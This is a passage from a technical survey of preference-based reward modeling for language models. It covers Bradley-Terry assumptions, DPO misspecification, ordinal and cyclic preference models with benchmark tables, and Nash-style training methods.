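Razin and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting where the language model has a separate parameter for each response, training can be arbitrarily slower with a reward model that orders every pair correctly than with one that orders almost every pair incorrectly. The inaccurate model orders at most a fraction 2/m of the pairs correctly, where m is the number of possible responses. For example, a reward function could place one good response far above all the others and reverse every remaining pair. It would order a fraction 2/m of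 the pairs correctly, and training would still move towards the good response. Experiments with language models of up to eight billion parameters supported the theory. In some of them, a learned reward with higher variance led to better results than the true reward did.

### What carries over from a fixed list

For a fixed list of items, balanced comparisons gave the win-rate order even when the Bradley-Terry model was false, because there was one likelihood equation per item. A reward model with shared features has only one equation per weight. In the toy model, the total number of facts in the winning responses must match the total expected under the model, but an individual response's wins need not match their expected number.

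The win-rate result holds again only if the network can give each response any score. As with a fixed list, each prompt's pairs must also be balanced or made of independent draws, because other ways of choosing pairs can give the wrong order even under SST.

A reward model can also violate monotonicity, which holds for a fixed list and means that an extra win never lowers an item relative to another. Suppose the only feature is the number of facts, and a response with three facts wins once more against a response with two. The weight on facts rises, so a response with four facts gains more than the winner does.

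DPO is further restricted because its rewards must come from a language model with a limited number of adjustable parameters. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show that this restriction can reverse the order of responses even when the raters follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly and the data are unlimited. In their example, responses 1, 2 and 3 have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The language model has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely.

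Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. The true reward of response 1 is higher by 1, so with β = 1, fitting gives θ ≈ 1. This also lowers the language model's probability of giving response 2, the best of the three, from 33% to 9%. The fitted model predicts that response 1 beats response 2 in 88% of comparisons, but the true rate is 27%. The average true reward falls from 2 to 1.85, so the language model is worse than before training.

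With equal numbers of comparisons, response 2 would rank first, but response 3 would rank above response 1, because no value of θ gives the true order. If the developer instead trained the language model with reinforcement learning on a correct reward model, θ would move in the other direction and the average reward would rise. Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified DPO with extra variables that let the fitted rewards move outside the restricted set.

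*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also concludes that DPO and RLHF can converge to very different language models, depending on the preferred and rejected responses in the data. Raheja and Pochhi report that, to be sure of finding the best language model, methods that learn from a fixed dataset need comparisons that cover every candidate model's responses, whereas reinforcement learning needs a dataset that covers only the best model's responses. Reinforcement learning needs less coverage because it generates new responses as it learns.

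### Models without a single score

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces each response's single score with a probability distribution over ratings on a finite scale. One response beats another if a rating drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the other's. A distribution with two peaks can represent disagreement among raters. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the scale is continuous and the ratings follow Gumbel distributions that differ only in location.

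The researchers also added labels of good, normal or bad to some responses. These labels indicate the absolute level of reward, which comparisons between responses to the same prompt do not determine.

The best model without the extra labels averaged 68.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 64.3% for a Bradley-Terry model. But the two started from different language models, and the lead came entirely from one benchmark, where the scores were 75.6% and 57.9%. The Bradley-Terry model scored higher on the other two.

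General preference models are designed to allow cycles. They give each response two or more numbers and combine them as in the formula a_i b_j − b_i a_j from the previous section. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that with two numbers per response, the model can't represent a cycle together with another response that beats every member of it. Such a response would require all the points in the cycle to lie on one side of a line through the origin, and points on one side of such a line have a clear order with no cycle. More numbers help, but for any fixed quantity of them, there is still some cycle that the model can't represent together with a response that beats all its members.

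Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score:

log-odds of i against j = (r_i − r_j) + cyclic term

The cyclic term is bounded, so a response with a large enough score beats every member of any cycle. If the cyclic term never exceeds 1 and one response scores 3 higher than every other, it wins at least 88% of its comparisons.

Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on the same data and tested them on RewardBench 2, which mainly asks a reward model to pick the best of four responses. The table gives the average accuracy in percent:

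| Model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| General preference model, 2 numbers | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| General preference model, 4 numbers | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| Hybrid, score plus 2 numbers | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| Hybrid, score plus 4 numbers | 57.12 | 70.67 |

Modeling cycles alone brought little or no improvement over Bradley-Terry, while the hybrid gained 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points. These gains are small, and removing one design feature from the hybrid changed its average by up to 1.1 points, sometimes improving it. With Llama, Bradley-Terry also beat the best hybrid in mathematics, 64.5% to 60.1%. The gains may not come from cycles, since Huang and colleagues found signs that the cyclic term had absorbed part of the ordinary ranking.

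Without a single score, training needs a different goal. As in Nash learning, Huang and colleagues look for a language model that no other model beats more than half the time. In each round, the method they build on multiplies the probability of every response by e^(ηP), where P is the response's win rate against the current model's own responses and η sets the step size, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the model plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the win rates are 0.5 for rock, 0.625 for paper and 0.375 for scissors, so paper becomes more common. The scores are again win rates, but the mix of opponents changes every round.

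Huang and colleagues' version starts with the ordinary score alone and gradually adds the cyclic term. With preference models based on Gemma 2B, the resulting language model won 46.8% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The unmodified method won 40.9% with a Bradley-Terry model and 42.1% with a general preference model. Part of the improvement may come from the gradual schedule, which accounted for 1.75 percentage points of the hybrid's 44.75% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, another benchmark judged by a language model.
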